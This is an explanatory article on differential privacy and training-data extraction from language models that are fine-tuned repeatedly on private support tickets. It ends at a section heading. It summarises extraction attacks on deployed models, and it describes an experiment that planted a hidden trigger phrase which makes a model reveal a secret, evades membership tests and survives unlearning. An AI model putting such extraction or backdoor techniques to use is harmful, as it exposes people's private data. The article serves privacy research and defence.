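# Differential privacy and training-data extraction from language models that are fine-tuned repeatedly on private data

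## What is training-data extraction, and what does differential privacy promise?

Training-data extraction means getting a language model to output text from its training data. Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on randomised procedures, such as model training, that limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of any result. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the condition in 2006 for the release of statistics, and it is now the main formal safeguard against extraction. Its theorems also cover repeated use of the same data. This matters to companies that repeatedly fine-tune a deployed model on private text, because each further run on the same data can weaken the protection.

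### How a model comes to hold its training text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn. Pretraining adjusts the model's numerical weights, often billions of them, to raise the probability of the tokens that come next in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues this adjustment on a smaller, chosen dataset to fit the model to a task. One complete round of fine-tuning is a fine-tuning run, and the version of the model it produces is a snapshot.

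This training procedure does not separate the general patterns of a language from the details of a single document. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model would score best on the training objective if it memorized what follows every prefix in its data. Real models memorize far less than this on average, but they come close to it on some passages.

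A model has memorised a passage when it gives that passage an unusually high probability because the passage was in its training data. Extraction is narrower because the model must also output the passage in response to a prompt. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the model's training data, with a later book by the same author, which could not have been. Passages covering 68.5% of the novel had a higher probability than any new prose in the later book, so the model had memorised them. But the threshold set by that new prose was near 10⁻²¹, and a passage with that probability would take longer than the age of the universe to appear. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could reliably extract only 12.3% of the novel word for word.

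Extraction gives an attacker text he did not have, whereas in membership inference he already has a text and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Membership inference can still do harm. If a clinic trains a model only on the records of patients with one disease, confirming that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they have the disease.

An attacker who extracts a text also learns that it was in the training data, unless the model would have produced it anyway. A model will repeat any sentence on request, and a good model can often finish a stock phrase it has never seen. Cooper and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public. It correctly completed the last ten tokens of 7.54% of the Wikipedia passages in its training data, but the false-positive rate, estimated from passages newer than the model, was 1.84%. About a quarter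 of the apparent extraction was therefore just predictable text. With endings of fifty tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so the share fell to about 5%.

### From a planted number to whole chapters

A language model can leak a secret that appears in only one sentence of its training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a small network of about 600,000 weights on five megabytes of financial news, to which they had added one sentence containing a social security number. The network was much too small to memorize all the news, and they took care not to overtrain it. Given the sentence's opening words and the first two to four digits, it completed the number. They also planted a random nine-digit number in a separate test and ranked all the possible alternatives by the probability the model assigned them. The planted number ranked first, about fifteen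 times as likely as the next. Such secrets, planted to measure leakage, are called canaries. Two years later, Carlini and colleagues examined 1,800 candidate passages generated by GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and found more than 600 that were verbatim from its training data, although the model showed little sign of overfitting.

Both experiments looked for exact copies. Later work also counts near-verbatim ones, because a copied address is still a leak if it is missing a comma. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave OLMo 2 32B the first fifty tokens of each of 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from its training data and examined the next fifty. The simplest check uses the continuation produced by choosing the most likely token at every step. A fuller check adds up the probabilities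 of all continuations that would count as a match and records an extraction if the sum reaches one in a thousand.

| How the continuation was judged | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token at every step | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Total probability of at least 1 in 1,000 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The usual test, which uses greedy decoding and counts only exact matches, found less than a quarter of the sequences that the broadest test found. The bottom row gives lower bounds because the search can miss matches. All the rates stayed near zero on text newer than the model. Among the three sizes of OLMo 2, the larger models leaked more.

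Training data can also be extracted from deployed products. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 76.8% of one novel from one commercial model and 70.3% from another, nearly word for word, without having to bypass either model's safeguards (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026).

These figures do not carry over directly to private data. Famous novels and Wikipedia articles circulate in many copies, and duplication is one of the strongest known causes of memorisation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), reports that models seldom memorise text that is rare in their training data, and a private record may occur only once. However, the survey also reports that models best retain data from late in training, and fine-tuning data come last.

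### A support assistant and a ten-digit number

Suppose a firm runs a support assistant on a language model. Every week it fine-tunes the model on customer tickets and deploys the new snapshot. One ticket contains a random ten-digit recovery code that the customer pasted in by mistake. Someone without access to the model has a one in ten billion chance of guessing the code.

The number is only a few tokens long. A match that short would prove little in ordinary prose, as the Wikipedia test showed, but a model can't predict random digits, however skilled it is. So if the assistant readily gives out this number, it has memorised it.

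The firm should try to filter such things out before training, but a filter catches only what its designers thought of, and a ten-digit number in a support ticket may be private or just an order reference. Differential privacy does not depend on recognising the secret. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe it as a promise from the holder of the data to the person the data describe that allowing the data to be used will not affect that person, whatever other information anyone has or later obtains. Taken literally, that would rule out learning anything from anyone, so the formal version allows a small, quantified effect.

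### The definition

A mechanism is a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and gives an output. In the running example, the mechanism is the fine-tuning run, which takes the tickets and produces a snapshot. Randomness is essential because, if the same data always gave the same output, changing one ticket could cause a definite change in the output.

Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one privacy unit. The unit is whatever the guarantee protects, and the firm has to choose whether that is one ticket, one stretch of text within a ticket, or everything one customer wrote. Papers also use different definitions of "differ". In *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019), neighbouring datasets have the same size and differ in the content of one record, whereas other papers define neighbours by adding or removing one record. The same ε therefore gives a slightly different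 guarantee under each definition.

A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

Let S be this week's tickets and S′ the same tickets without the one that holds the number. E can be any set of snapshots, such as those that complete "my recovery code is" with the customer's ten digits. Including the ticket can raise the firm's probability of ending up with a snapshot in E to at most e^ε times the probability without the ticket, plus δ. The same bound holds with S and S′ swapped.

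The probabilities come only from the mechanism's random choices. The definition contains no assumption about how typical the tickets are, so the guarantee holds however unusual one person's details are, as the Harvard Privacy Tools Project stresses in *Differential Privacy*. The firm needs this property because a random number in a ticket is extremely unusual data.

The factor e^ε grows fast, from about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 to 2.7 at ε = 1, 81 at ε = 4.4 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. The term δ allows for outcomes in which the e^ε bound fails. It has to be very small, because a mechanism that publishes the entire dataset with probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing satisfies the definition with ε = 0. Practitioners often set δ somewhat below one divided by the number of records. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

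Randomised response, a survey technique older than differential privacy, illustrates the arithmetic. The firm asks its customers whether they have ever shared their password. Each customer tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says yes for heads or no for tails.

- A customer who has shared her password says yes with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.
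- A customer who has not says yes with probability 1/4.

The ratio is 3 for either answer, so the procedure satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A yes doesn't prove that a customer has shared a password, but the firm can still estimate the fraction p of customers who have, because the expected fraction of yeses is 1/4 + p/2. If 40% say yes, p is about 30%.

### Privacy as a test between two datasets

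The bound on probability ratios is equivalent to a limit on how well an attacker who sees the output can tell whether it came from S or S′. The attacker is assumed to have unlimited computing power and to know every other ticket and the exact text of the one in question, but not whether that ticket was included. This is the most favourable case of membership inference for the attacker, so real attackers, who know less, can do no better.

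The attacker can make a false positive, by declaring the ticket present when it was absent, or a false negative, by missing it when it was there. Always answering "present" avoids every false negative, so the two error rates must be judged together. Under pure ε-differential privacy, an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate α can detect a ticket with probability at most the smaller of e^ε·α and 1 − e^(−ε)·(1 − α). In the password survey, someone willing to accuse 5% of innocent customers will catch at most 15% of the guilty ones.

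Dong and colleagues turned this interpretation into a separate definition of privacy. Their trade-off function f gives the lowest false-negative rate that any test can reach at each false-positive rate α. A higher curve means better privacy. Under perfect privacy, f(α) = 1 − α, which is what blind guessing achieves. A mechanism is f-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets, no attacker can achieve a false-negative rate below f(α) at any false-positive rate α.

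One family of curves stands out. Draw a single number from a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean is either 0 or μ, and ask which of the two it was. A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy, or μ-GDP, if spotting one unit's presence is at least as hard as that. In symbols,

f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

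A noisy count meets this condition exactly. Suppose the firm publishes the number of tickets that mentioned a refund, after adding normal noise with standard deviation σ. One ticket changes the true count by at most 1. The attacker must then tell apart two bell curves with standard deviation σ whose centres are 1 apart, so μ = 1/σ. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives μ = 1, and doubling the noise gives μ = 0.5. DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, also adds normal noise, but it adds it to the training updates at every step.

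As a rough guide, Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3 little privacy is left, because an attacker can keep both error rates to about 7%.

A μ-GDP guarantee is worth a whole family of (ε, δ) pairs. For each ε the smallest valid δ is

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

With μ = 1, this gives ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε ≈ 6.5 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The mechanism is the same in both cases, so ε is not very informative without its δ.

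Even the full pair loses a good deal. Anyone who learns only that a mechanism is (4.4, 10⁻⁵)-differentially private has to allow for the worst mechanism that fits the description, and that one is much leakier than a noisy count with μ = 1. The formulas give these ceilings on the attacker's chance of detecting a ticket that is there:

| False-positive rate | Detection ceiling if μ = 1 | Detection ceiling from (4.4, 10⁻⁵) alone |
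|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 81% |
| 5% | 26% | 99% |
| 10% | 39% | 99% |

The gap appears in practice. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, examined the settings of a published image classifier trained with DP-SGD. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the full analysis capped detection at 61%, whereas the (ε, δ) pair at δ = 10⁻⁵ would have allowed 99.95%. The Census Bureau announced ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for the 2020 US census, which, taken alone, permits almost certain detection. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, found that the guarantee from which the Bureau derived that figure limits an attacker, at a false-positive rate of 5%, as much as pure differential privacy with ε of about 2.9 would.

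Gomez and colleagues conclude that people who train models should report μ. This suits DP-SGD, because the Gaussian curve matched the true one almost perfectly in the examples they studied. Terada and colleagues show that when the noise isn't Gaussian, the curve can fit so loosely that comparing μ puts two mechanisms in the wrong order. Also, μ can be converted to an (ε, δ) pair, but a firm that knows only the pair (4.4, 10⁻⁵) cannot conclude that μ = 1.

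So far this concerns detection, but the customer is worried about extraction. Successful extraction also allows detection, because if the assistant gives out the ten digits, the attacker can conclude that the ticket was in the training data and will almost never be wrong. A mechanism that makes detection hard must therefore also make extraction hard, to a degree that depends on how easily the attacker could have guessed the digits without the model.

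### What happens to the output afterwards

No computation on a mechanism's output can weaken the guarantee, as long as the computation does not use the private data again. This is called the post-processing property. It holds because the original bound already covers everything an attacker could do with the output, including any transformation that might make detection easier.

If the firm trains this week's snapshot of the support assistant with differential privacy, the guarantee also covers every answer the snapshot gives, because each answer is computed from the snapshot. The guarantee holds however many prompts an attacker sends and however cleverly they are written. It still holds if the attacker gets past the assistant's refusals or steals the weights. Filters and refusal training offer no such guarantee, since each new trick may defeat them.

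A computation counts as post-processing only if it does not use the private data again. If the assistant also looks up old tickets while it answers, the snapshot's guarantee does not cover its replies, because they draw on those tickets directly. Next week's fine-tuning run is not post-processing either if it uses the same tickets. The rules of composition then determine the joint guarantee for the two runs.

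### When one secret sits in several records

Now suppose the customer wrote three tickets in the same week and pasted the number into each. If the privacy unit is one ticket, the guarantee compares datasets that differ in one ticket, so both datasets contain at least two copies of the number. The customer then has only group privacy, a weaker guarantee that covers several tickets together.

Under pure differential privacy, removing one ticket changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, so removing all three, one at a time, changes it by at most a factor of e^(3ε). In general, a guarantee of ε for one unit becomes kε for a group of k units. The same argument relates the two definitions of neighbouring datasets. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so an ε that holds for adding or removing a record becomes at most 2ε for replacing one.

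A μ-GDP guarantee for one unit becomes a kμ-GDP guarantee for a group of k units. In the refund count, three tickets can change the true number by up to 3 while the noise stays the same, so the two bell curves can be three times as far apart. If μ = 1 for a single ticket, an attacker with a 1% false-positive rate detects one ticket at most 9% of the time and the group of three at most 75% of the time.

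The guarantee weakens more when δ is positive, because each step of the chain also multiplies the δ carried over from the step before. For three tickets at (4.4, 10⁻⁵), ε becomes 13.2 and δ becomes about 0.07, which is a very weak guarantee.

Group privacy is thus the formal counterpart of the finding that duplicated text leaks more, and it makes the choice of unit as important as the choice of ε. Experts consulted for *We Need a Standard* (2025) listed the unit of privacy among nine kinds of information they consider essential to communicating a guarantee. If the firm wants to protect customers, it can define the unit as all of one customer's tickets. It will then need to add more noise for the same ε or cap the number of tickets it uses from each customer.

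### What the promise leaves out

Differential privacy limits how much more anyone can learn because one unit was included in the data, but not what they can learn from everybody else's data. Dwork and Roth illustrate this with a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. The study may harm a man who smokes, because an insurer who knows he smokes may raise his premium. But the study would have reached the same finding without his record, so under the definition it leaked nothing about him.

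The support assistant will behave in the same way. If hundreds of tickets report that a certain router fails after an update, the model will learn this, and anyone who knows that a customer owns that router can infer her problem. The firm wants the model to learn such things. But the model could also learn an unwanted pattern if the secret itself follows one. If the firm built its recovery codes from each customer's postcode and sign-up date, the model could learn the rule from other people's tickets and reproduce her code without ever having seen it, and no setting of ε would rule that out. This is why the number in the running case is random. Other people's tickets contain no information about it, so the assistant can reproduce it only by learning it from her ticket or by a lucky guess.

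## How far does the guarantee limit extraction?

How much protection a given ε provides depends on the odds of that lucky guess. Let κ, the baseline guess probability, be an attacker's best chance of guessing the secret without access to the snapshot trained on it. For ten random digits and a single guess, κ is 10⁻¹⁰. If the fine-tuning run is f-differentially private, access to the snapshot raises the attacker's chance to at most 1 − f(κ).

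### From detecting a ticket to extracting its contents

The attacker can study the snapshot in any way before writing down one code. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) bounds his success in four steps.

1. Pick one possible code, say 4071936528. Whether the attacker writes down this code depends only on the snapshot and his own random choices, so his answer doubles as a test for a ticket that contains it. The test's false-positive rate α is his chance of writing the code when the firm trained without the ticket. Its detection rate is his chance of writing it when the firm trained with the ticket, which is exactly the chance of extraction. Differential privacy caps the detection rate at 1 − f(α).
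2. Average over all the codes the customer might have had. An attacker who always writes 1234567890 has α = 1 for that code and α = 0 for every other. This unevenness can't help him, because 1 − f is concave, meaning that each further rise in the false-positive rate buys less detection. By Jensen's inequality, his average success is at most 1 − f at the average α.
3. The average α is at most κ. A snapshot trained without the ticket tells the attacker nothing new about the code, so whatever he writes is a blind guess, and no blind guess succeeds more often than κ.
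4. Since 1 − f never falls as α rises, his success is at most 1 − f(κ).

For the three usual forms of the guarantee, the ceiling on extraction is:

- under pure ε-differential privacy, the smaller of e^ε·κ and 1 − e^(−ε)·(1 − κ);
- under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, at most e^ε·κ + δ;
- under μ-GDP, Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ).

These are the earlier detection ceilings with κ in place of the false-positive rate. As before, they do not depend on the number of prompts. But if the attacker may give m final answers, κ becomes the chance that the best list of m guesses contains the secret. A thief who can try a million codes on the firm's reset page starts from κ = 10⁻⁴, so locking the page after a few attempts is still worthwhile.

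The ceiling applies to an average over possible secrets and over the random noise in training. A ceiling of one in a million therefore allows a procedure that nearly always produces a harmless snapshot but, one time in a million, produces one that outputs the code.

The idea predates language-model extraction games. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, introduced reconstruction robustness, a cap on the chance that an attacker who knows every other record recovers the missing one to within a chosen error. They defined κ as the success rate of the best attack that ignores the model, and proved that the attacker's chance of success is at most e^ε·κ. The bound also covers near misses if κ counts them. If a code with one wrong digit is still useful to the attacker, each guess covers 91 codes instead of one, and κ rises to 9.1 × 10⁻⁹.

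Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, then derived a tighter bound for DP-SGD and built an attack whose success against image classifiers closely matched the bound. They also found that reconstruction success can differ considerably between training settings with the same (ε, δ), which is another reason to keep the whole trade-off function.

*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) showed that 1 − f(κ) bounds all three risks in its title. For the state-level tables of the 2020 US census, a standard analysis allowed an attacker inferring a personal attribute to gain more than 99 percentage points over his baseline, while the paper's bound allowed at most 52. Setting the noise by the tighter bound reduced the noise needed for the same risk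 by about 20%, and accuracy in one text-classification task rose from 52% to 70%.

### The same ε for a hard secret and an easy one

With ε = 5, the factor e^ε is about 148, so the ceiling for the ten-digit code is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, or one chance in 67 million. If the ticket instead contained a number with only 100 equally likely values, such as the last two digits of a bank card, κ would be 1%. The product e^ε·κ would then exceed 1, so the ceiling would come from the second pure formula and equal 1 − e⁻⁵ × 0.99, or about 99.3%.

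A mechanism can reach this 99.3% limit. Suppose the firm publishes a single two-digit number. If exactly one ticket contains such a number, the firm publishes the true value with probability 99.3% and otherwise one of the other 99 at random. If no ticket or several tickets contain one, it publishes a random value. The true value is then about 99 times as likely with the ticket as without it, which is within the permitted factor of 148, and each wrong value is less likely by the full factor of 148. The mechanism therefore satisfies ε = 5 but reveals the secret almost every time. Che and colleagues use a general version of this construction to prove that nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions about the mechanism or the secret.

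Private training adds Gaussian noise and does not behave like that mechanism, so its own trade-off function gives a tighter limit on extracting easy secrets. The next table compares the limits for pure differential privacy, for a mechanism with μ = 1, and for the same mechanism when the firm reports only the pair (4.4, 10⁻⁵).

| Secret, one guess | κ | Pure, ε = 5 | μ = 1 | (4.4, 10⁻⁵) alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
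| Ten random digits | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Random four-digit PIN | 10⁻⁴ | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| One of 100 equal values | 10⁻² | 99% | 9% | 81% |

In the top right cell, nearly all of the ceiling comes from δ. Once e^ε·κ is well below δ, making the secret harder to guess barely lowers the ceiling, so a firm that relies on the (ε, δ) guarantee has to choose δ based on how much extraction risk it will accept.

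### How unpredictable must a secret be?

Che and colleagues turn the bound into a rule about the secret. Min-entropy measures unpredictability by the single likeliest value: if that value has probability p, the min-entropy is −log₂ p bits. Under pure differential privacy, an attacker with m guesses succeeds with probability at most τ whenever

min-entropy ≥ ε·log₂ e + log₂(m/τ).

Applying the rule requires no other knowledge of how the secrets are distributed. For ε = 5, one guess and a tolerated risk τ of 1%, the threshold is 7.2 + 6.6, or about 13.9 bits. Ten random digits have 33.2 bits, which is well above the threshold. A random four-digit PIN has 13.3 bits and falls just below it. When all values are equally likely and τ is at most one half, the threshold is exact, meaning that for any secret below it, some mechanism with that ε leaks the secret with probability greater than τ.

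Each additional unit of ε uses up 1.44 bits of the secret's unpredictability. The risk of extracting the ten-digit code would stay below 1% up to ε = 18.4, although at that value an attacker could tell with near certainty that the ticket was in the training data. This explains why weak guarantees have stopped reconstruction in experiments. An image contains far more unknown detail than a PIN, so reconstructing it takes a larger ε. Hayes and colleagues gave their attack every intermediate training update, and it began to recover handwritten digits only at some ε between 100 and 1,000, and small colour photographs only at some ε between 1,000 and 10,000.

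If a secret has only two possible values, extracting it amounts to telling two datasets apart. Balle and colleagues used this to prove a converse, that a mechanism must be differentially private if it sufficiently limits exact reconstruction for every such pair of records, at suitable prior odds.

The guarantee weakens quickly when more than one ticket contains the code. If k tickets contain it, a per-ticket guarantee of ε becomes kε. At ε = 5, the upper bound on the probability of extraction rises to about 2 in a million with two tickets, 1 in 3,000 with three, 5% with four and more than 99% with five.

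### Whose guess sets the baseline?

κ depends on what the attacker already knows. Che and colleagues compute it from the distribution of the secret given all of his side information, including the rest of the training data. If other tickets reveal the code, or the rule behind it, κ is close to 1 and the bound permits almost anything.

Skewed distributions cause a different difficulty. Suppose the secret is a password and one customer in a hundred uses the same popular one. The attacker's best blind guess is that password, so κ is 1%, and the pure ceiling at ε = 5 is again 99%. The same ceiling applies to a customer with a long random password, although hers is far harder to guess. Because κ comes from the most likely value, a sophisticated attack can recover a rare record without contradicting the bound. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) criticises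 reconstruction robustness for this reason, and instead computes the baseline for the specific guess that an attack produces.

For ordinary prose, κ is also hard to estimate. Min-entropy depends on the most likely continuation, so it can be low even when the particular secret is improbable. Substituting surprisal, the improbability that a model without the private data assigns to that secret, can therefore make the secret look safer than it is. Che and colleagues planted artificial secrets drawn from a language model, then searched for the most likely continuation of each opening. In one set of 240 secrets, 140 were above the safety threshold when measured by surprisal but below it according to the search. The same was true of 58 secrets in another set of 120.

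When someone tests a privacy claim by planting canaries, what the result shows depends on how easy the canaries are to guess. At ε = 5, recovering a two-digit canary nine times out of ten is consistent with the claim, but recovering ten random digits that often would refute it. In one simulation at ε = 1, Che and colleagues used lists of four guesses and extracted canaries from a skewed distribution 41% of the time, which is within the guarantee's 76% ceiling for those canaries. Under the same mechanism, they extracted uniformly random canaries with 10 bits of min-entropy about 1% of the time.

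### The case that privacy and extraction are separate

Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, argue that limits on telling datasets apart are neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing extraction. They set out five attacks as games:

- distinguishing two datasets that differ in one record, the test behind differential privacy;
- membership inference;
- attribute inference, where the attacker predicts a missing part of a record;
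- reconstruction of a record;
- data extraction.

The first four games measure only how much the attacker improves on the prior success rate p₀, which he could achieve without the trained model. In the extraction game, he wins whenever the model emits the protected text, no matter how likely that text was beforehand.

GPT-2 fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron illustrates the difference between a fragment's extraction risk and how much fine-tuning added to that risk. Some short fragments were already likely under the original model and remained likely after fine-tuning, so their extraction risk was high although fine-tuning had added little. Other fragments became many times more likely but still had almost no chance of appearing in the output.

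Their formal argument compares ceilings for the two kinds of game. At ε = 0.1, an attacker who tries to distinguish two datasets gains an advantage of at most 5%. If p₀ is one half, the reconstruction bound they use allows him to produce the text up to 52% of the time. They show that whenever p₀ is above one third, the ceiling on extraction exceeds the ceiling on distinguishing at every ε. For the ten-digit code, the ceiling on extraction is much lower than the ceiling on distinguishing. At ε = 5 it is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, while the ceiling on the distinguishing advantage is 98.7%.

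A private model can still leak text. For example, a model that was never trained on the firm's tickets gives them perfect privacy but can still reproduce *Hamlet*. Comparing two upper bounds does not by itself show that such a model exists.

Liu and colleagues therefore propose measuring resistance to extraction directly. They call a model's interface (l, b)-inextractable for a protected dataset if an attacker needs at least 2^b expected queries to make it emit any protected run of at least l tokens. To estimate b, they assume the attacker can tune the sampling settings separately for every token. If the model ranks the correct token r-th, the attacker can produce it with probability at most 1/r. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage bounds the attacker's chance of extracting it in one query. For a passage of ten tokens that all rank second, the bound is 1/1,024, so b = 10. If every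 token ranks first, b = 0. The value of b for the whole dataset is the lowest for any protected passage.

This standard applies to one finished model and one list of texts, so it does not cover the next snapshot. The firm can estimate it without training a second model for comparison, but whoever computes it must have the protected texts.

### What Che and colleagues answer

The extraction bound also implies that if an attacker can extract a secret from an f-differentially private run with probability above τ, then κ was too large for the bound to keep the risk at τ. For pure differential privacy and τ up to one half, this means κ > e^(−ε)·τ. Every example of a model that is private yet extractable must therefore involve a secret with κ above this value, including any of Liu and colleagues' examples that fit the same game. Their sufficient condition, a prior above one third, is well within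 this range.

However, how easy a secret must be to guess to fall in this region depends on ε. With τ = 1% and ε = 5, the region begins at secrets with a one in 15,000 chance of being guessed, which few people would call easy to guess. With ε = 20, the region includes even a random ten-digit code.

The two papers also count different things. Liu and colleagues count the queries made until the protected text appears in any output, whether or not the attacker recognises it. Che and colleagues allow unlimited queries in their game but require the attacker to commit to a short list of guesses. A model with no information about the customer will eventually print her ten-digit code if someone requests enough random numbers. This ends the count in the first game but doesn't help the attacker in the second, because he cannot tell her code from the billions of others. Che and colleagues accept that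 the games are not equivalent and claim only that their bound covers the examples that can be translated from one to the other.

Their answer is convincing when the secret is a random code in a support ticket. The harm is that a stranger learns the code, and he hasn't learned it until he can distinguish it from other possible codes.

The objection still holds for text that does harm merely by appearing in the output. A famous novel has κ near 1, since the attacker, or a model pretrained on the public web, can produce it without the firm's data. If a customer pastes a chapter into a ticket, private fine-tuning limits what that ticket adds, but the assistant can still reproduce the chapter from its pretraining, so the copyright holder is no better off. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) makes the same point about limits on membership inference, which do not stop a model from emitting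 a string for reasons unrelated to the private copy. The same applies to widely repeated boilerplate and facts that many customers mention.

Such an appearance also does not prove that the private copy leaked. Cooper and colleagues tried a method in which finding a short prompt that elicits a chosen sentence counts as evidence that the model memorised it. With Llama 2 13B, they found such prompts for an ice hockey player's widely quoted remark and for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

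### Why a low memorisation score is no certificate

A firm could measure how much the snapshot has memorised instead of relying on proofs. The measurements that take the least compute use loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. Auditors compare the losses of training texts with those of other texts, or measure counterfactual memorisation, which is how much the model's score on a text improves because that text was in the training data.

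Differential privacy also caps that improvement, but this cap doesn't depend on how guessable the secret is. Che and colleagues prove that under pure differential privacy, the improvement, measured from 0 to 1, is at most tanh(ε/2), which is 0.99 at ε = 5. The ten-digit code could thus have a memorisation score close to the maximum while its chance of extraction stayed below 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

A text can score high on a loss-based test and still be hard to extract. If a snapshot split its probability equally between the true digit and a random decoy at every position, it would give the full code a probability of 1/1,024. That is about ten million times the blind rate, so any loss-based test would flag the code, but the attacker would still face 1,024 equally likely candidates. Che and colleagues planted a similar structure, with 256 candidates, in a model with 410 million weights. A loss test separated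 the secret perfectly from unseen text, but greedy decoding failed to produce it. Lists of sixteen guesses contained the secret in one of sixteen trials, as expected from chance among 256 candidates.

A loss-based score can also miss text that an attacker can extract, which is the more dangerous failure. The score uses only the model's predictions of each token from the text before it, but a model can also reproduce the text in response to an unrelated prompt. Che and colleagues fine-tuned two models, each with about 1.5 billion weights, to output a secret when given a reserved phrase. The phrase recovered the secret in at least 98% of attempts, while the secret's natural opening never did. When the secrets were one or two tokens long, the best commonly deployed membership test detected only 8% to 23% of them at a 5% false-positive rate. At sixteen tokens it detected at least 94%, because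 the models had also learned how the secret's tokens follow one another. A test that trains comparison models, and so needs more computation, detected the secrets at every length.

They then ran standard methods for removing a text from a trained model until a verification tool reported success. In three of the four combinations of model and method, the phrase still recovered the secret every time, and in the fourth it did so in 81% of attempts.

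These experiments assume that someone who controls the training run wants to hide a leak. When Che and colleagues also trained on the document containing the secret, the memorisation scores rose sharply and the leak was no longer hidden. An honest firm is therefore less likely to miss a leak in this way, but *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that neither memorisation nor membership scores reliably predict which individual examples become extractable. The number of repetitions at which extraction starts to rise sharply also varies considerably between models and training runs. *Leak It* (2026) finds that averages over a whole dataset miss verbatim leaks of single documents, and that these leaks are concentrated in computer code.

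Liu and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In their tests, raw loss tracked extraction fairly well, and more closely than scores that correct for a text's predictability. The correction makes a score better suited to testing whether a text was in the training data, but it discounts predictability, which is part of what makes a text easy for the model to produce.

A direct extraction test avoids these proxies, but it covers only the prompts that the tester tries. The bound 1 − f(κ) covers all prompts, including a reserved phrase that nobody has discovered. If a training procedure always made the model reveal the customer's random code in response to such a phrase, an attacker who knew the phrase could extract the code every time. Pure differential privacy rules this out for any finite ε. The bound applies only to the snapshot, so it does not cover another system that Che and colleagues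 built, which leaves the model unchanged and looks up the secret when it receives the phrase.

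## How do privacy guarantees add up?

The ceiling 1 − f(κ) applies to one snapshot, but outputs that are harmless separately can reveal a great deal together. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer that pays for health benefits and so learns how many employees are receiving prenatal care. The number alone identifies nobody, but if it rises by one on the day a woman joins the company, her employer can guess that she is pregnant.

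Adding fresh noise to every count would hide her in any single comparison, but with enough counts from before and after she joined, the employer could average the noise away. Composition theorems give the combined privacy guarantee for several mechanisms run on the same data.

### Privacy loss

Suppose a mechanism M runs on a dataset S and gives the output y. The privacy loss of y, compared with a neighbouring dataset S′, is

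ln( Pr[M(S) = y] / Pr[M(S′) = y] ).

A loss of zero means that y is equally likely under both datasets, so it is not evidence for either. A positive loss means that y is evidence for S, the true dataset, and a negative loss means that it is evidence for the wrong one. The loss, usually written Z, is random because the output is random. In the password survey, the loss is ln 3 when a customer's reply is true and −ln 3 when it is false.

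Pure ε-differential privacy means that Z never exceeds ε for any pair of neighbouring datasets. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, Z exceeds ε with probability at most δ. The exact condition, which is slightly weaker, is that the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z)) is at most δ.

Privacy losses add when mechanisms use independent randomness. For two such mechanisms, the probability of seeing both y₁ and y₂ is the product of their separate probabilities, under both S and S′. The ratio of the pair's probability under S to that under S′ is therefore the product of the two separate ratios, and its logarithm is the sum of the two losses. For k mechanisms, the total loss is Z = Z₁ + … + Z_k. The composition theorems differ only in how they bound this sum.

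### Basic composition

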